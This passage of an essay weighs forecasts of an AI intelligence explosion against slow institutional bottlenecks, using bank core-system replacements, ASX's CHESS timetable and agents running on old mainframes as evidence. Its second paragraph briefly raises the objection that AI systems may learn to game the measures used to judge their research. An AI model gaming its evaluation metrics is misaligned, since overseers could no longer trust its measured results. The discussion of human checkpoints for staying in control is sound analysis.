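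The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position over about three months in the second half of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check an answer. He argues that AI research is similar because a company can measure whether a new training method works and doesn't much care why.

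One objection is that somebody has to choose the measure, and AI systems may learn to game it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that many measures are hard to game, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Kapoor and colleagues found contrary evidence. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

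Weak links may exist inside AI companies too. A reader commenting on Thomas Kwa's LessWrong post about how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers notes that if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and those things are a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their useful output. Narayanan argues more generally, in a Substack note on Anthropic's figures, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck weighs against a strict limit in the next year, but most of its evidence concerned tasks with clear answers.

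In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks there is a better than even chance of one before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10–20% because he sees too little evidence that the self-improvement loop would run for long, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that even a 10–20% chance is high enough that civilization needs a plan.

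None of them expects AI companies to wait for banks to retire COBOL. Patel agrees with the economists that automating well-scoped coding with today's agents can't directly transform much of the economy. Patel estimates that IT is about 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding is a small part of IT. They disagree about whether narrow gains in AI research lead to general ability soon afterwards.

If Patel is right, AI will match the best experts in every field before Canada has moved all its departments to the new payroll system, and years before the Department of Health and Human Services finishes its replacement.

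### Whether the bottlenecks would yield

AI that good could do more than write code. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any task a person can, including managing other AIs. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that agents will speed up coding twentyfold but barely speed up cutover and approval, as in the worked timetable for a bank.

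Much of cutover and approval is ordinary work, such as preparing evidence, answering a reviewer's questions, chasing suppliers and planning rehearsals. A capable enough AI could do this at all 24 companies whose software has to be ready for CHESS. If one of them was falling behind, the AI could spot it months before anyone admitted it.

Permission is different, because a more skilled AI doesn't automatically get it. An AI negotiator might design simpler pay rules for Canada under which no employee loses money, and the unions could still reject them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which persists even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Evidence does persuade people eventually, but they usually want to watch a system work for a while first, and neither the AI nor its owner decides how long that takes.

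Some work has to wait for fixed dates, such as year-ends. Better simulations can replace part of a parallel run, but only with the regulator's permission, which is itself an obstacle.

People may also choose to keep some of these steps. Narayanan thinks human involvement between automated tasks is useful because it gives people enough chances to stay in control. A bank could save several months by letting AI systems write the code, judge the tests and approve the switch, but it would then have no one left who might notice if the systems had all made the same mistake.

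Fear could instead speed up the replacement of old software. Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm, and gives hacking the financial system as an example. A bank whose old software has known security holes might decide that a hurried replacement is safer than another five years of exposure, and its regulator might agree. In wartime or after a serious attack, approvals that used to take eight months could probably take weeks. Past projects provide little evidence of how institutions would behave under that kind of pressure.

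### Ways around a rewrite

An institution can benefit from AI without replacing its old software. If workarounds are good enough, slow rewrites will hardly delay AI's economic effect.

Agents can operate old systems through the screens that employees use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes bank staff who read a balance off a decades-old terminal and type it into a newer web form. An AI model can do the same, and unlike older scripted robots, it adjusts when the screen changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes a screen task in about half the time its predecessor took. But even the best AI completes long, realistic tasks less than a third of the time. In a bank, a task that stops halfway can leave a customer's new address in one system and the old one in another, so someone has to check. This weakness may not last, because the models are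 improving fast.

Banks can also give agents a direct connection to their systems. PYMNTS's *AI Expands Banks' Options for Modernizing Legacy Cores* (2026) lists two kinds: APIs, which let one program send requests to another, and MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. These are more dependable than reading a screen. Someone has to build them, but coding agents are good at that. The article also reports that 95% of financial firms make wide use of newer AI in their data and technology work. This shows that banks are willing to use AI, but not that they give it access to the ledger.

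Vendors already sell agents that run on top of banks' old core systems. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* (2026), the outsourcing company Sutherland and the software company FlowX.AI offer more than 220 of them. FlowX.AI says one European lender cut manual handoffs in its credit process by 80% and another institution cut the operating costs of lending by 40%, but it doesn't name either one, so outsiders can't check the figures. Another company, Kastle, raised $24 million in September for similar work. Its customers give an agent more access only as the agent's performance justifies it. A collections agent, for instance, can process a payment but can't reverse one. Banks that use these agents avoid migrating their core systems, but they still decide slowly how far to trust the agents.

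IBM recommends improving the old programs where they are. Baker (2026), in *Today’s AI Has Plenty of Tools. What Companies Need is a Builder*, says about 80% of a typical company's application code works fine, so a company should update the other 20% and leave the rest on the mainframe. Baker runs IBM's mainframe business and naturally prefers this approach, but it is still sensible for many banks. Royal Bank of Canada is using AI to work out how its systems depend on each other before it modernizes them, and ANZ, an Australian bank, is using modern development methods on the mainframe to deliver changes faster. Neither example comes with a figure, but a Swiss insurer raised the share of quotes that turned into sales by 7% in six months by running AI on data that stayed on its mainframe.

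New firms can start without any old software. A new bank could have agents write its ledger in a few weeks and run almost everything with AI. It would still need a license, access to the same payment networks as everyone else, and customers, who rarely switch banks. Even in the year of TSB's failure, fewer than 2% of its customers moved to another bank. New firms also can't replace a tax authority.

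| Way around | What gets faster | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that use the old screens | Looking things up and retyping them | The ledger, its nightly schedule and the screens |
| New interfaces | Building apps and agents | The ledger and its nightly schedule |
| Improvement on the mainframe | Changes to selected programs | The platform and its supplier |
| New firms | Work inside the new firm | Licensing, shared payment networks and customers' habits |

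These workarounds remove much of the bottleneck for economic output but little of the bottleneck for institutional change. Suppose a loan takes ten days to process, eight in handoffs between staff and two waiting for overnight runs. If agents cut handoff time by 80%, the loan takes 3.6 days, so the bank gets most of the gain without changing its COBOL code.

It is harder to predict whether the bank will then remove the two nights. They used to be a fifth of the wait and are now more than half, so customers and managers will notice them more. Removing them would have made the old process 1.25 times as fast, and would make the new one 2.25 times as fast. On the other hand, the bank is under less pressure to change anything, and each new agent adds a dependency on the old system that needs testing when the system changes. Banks that added phone apps on top of their old ledgers mostly chose to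 keep those ledgers, so the reasons to leave the old system in place have probably been stronger so far.

### What rewrites can and can't tell us about takeoff

A port like Bun's shows that agents can produce and debug a very large program under one engineer's direction, and that a company that owns its code can put the result into use within weeks. It provides almost no evidence of how fast a benefits agency could do the same.

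A slow replacement at a bank is weak evidence in the other direction. Patel, Kokotajlo and Narayanan could all predict that a bank starting today will still be partly on its mainframe in 2028. The outcome that would separate them is a fast one. Suppose the slow-diffusion view gives a 5% chance that some large bank will complete a full core replacement within two years of starting, by the end of 2029, and the view that bottlenecks yield gives a 30% chance. If a bank does it, the odds shift toward the second view by a factor of six. If no bank does, they shift back only by a factor of about 1.4. (The percentages are invented, but any reasonable choice gives the same lopsided result.)

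Whole replacements also finish too late to serve as a warning. By the time a bank that starts in January 2027 has switched over, Kokotajlo's forecast of an explosion before 2029 will already have come true or failed. Individual steps of a replacement are more useful to watch because they finish sooner, as are signs unrelated to banks.

| What to watch | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Agents' open-ended research papers start to pass expert review, and AI companies keep speeding up on messy tasks as well as well-defined ones | A software intelligence explosion |
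| The speedup at AI companies levels off near twofold although the models keep getting better at coding | Weak links inside AI research |
| Regulators accept simulated year-ends or shorter parallel runs, and several large banks retire their mainframes within two years of starting | Bottlenecks that yield |
| New ledgers pass every test and then wait years for a cutover | Slow diffusion |
| Named banks report large savings from agents on old cores, and output grows much faster while the cores stay | Legacy software matters little for economic growth |
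| Governments decide on new benefits or taxes and can't pay or collect them for years because of software | Legacy software matters a lot for the response to AI |

These signs can appear together. AI's abilities could explode while ledgers wait years for a cutover, because different organizations control the two.

One of the earliest tests is ASX's review, planned for late 2026, of the timetable for the second CHESS release. If coding was holding the software suppliers back, they should be able to agree to launch well before April 2029. If they keep that date or postpone it, their reasons will show which of the other steps is limiting them.
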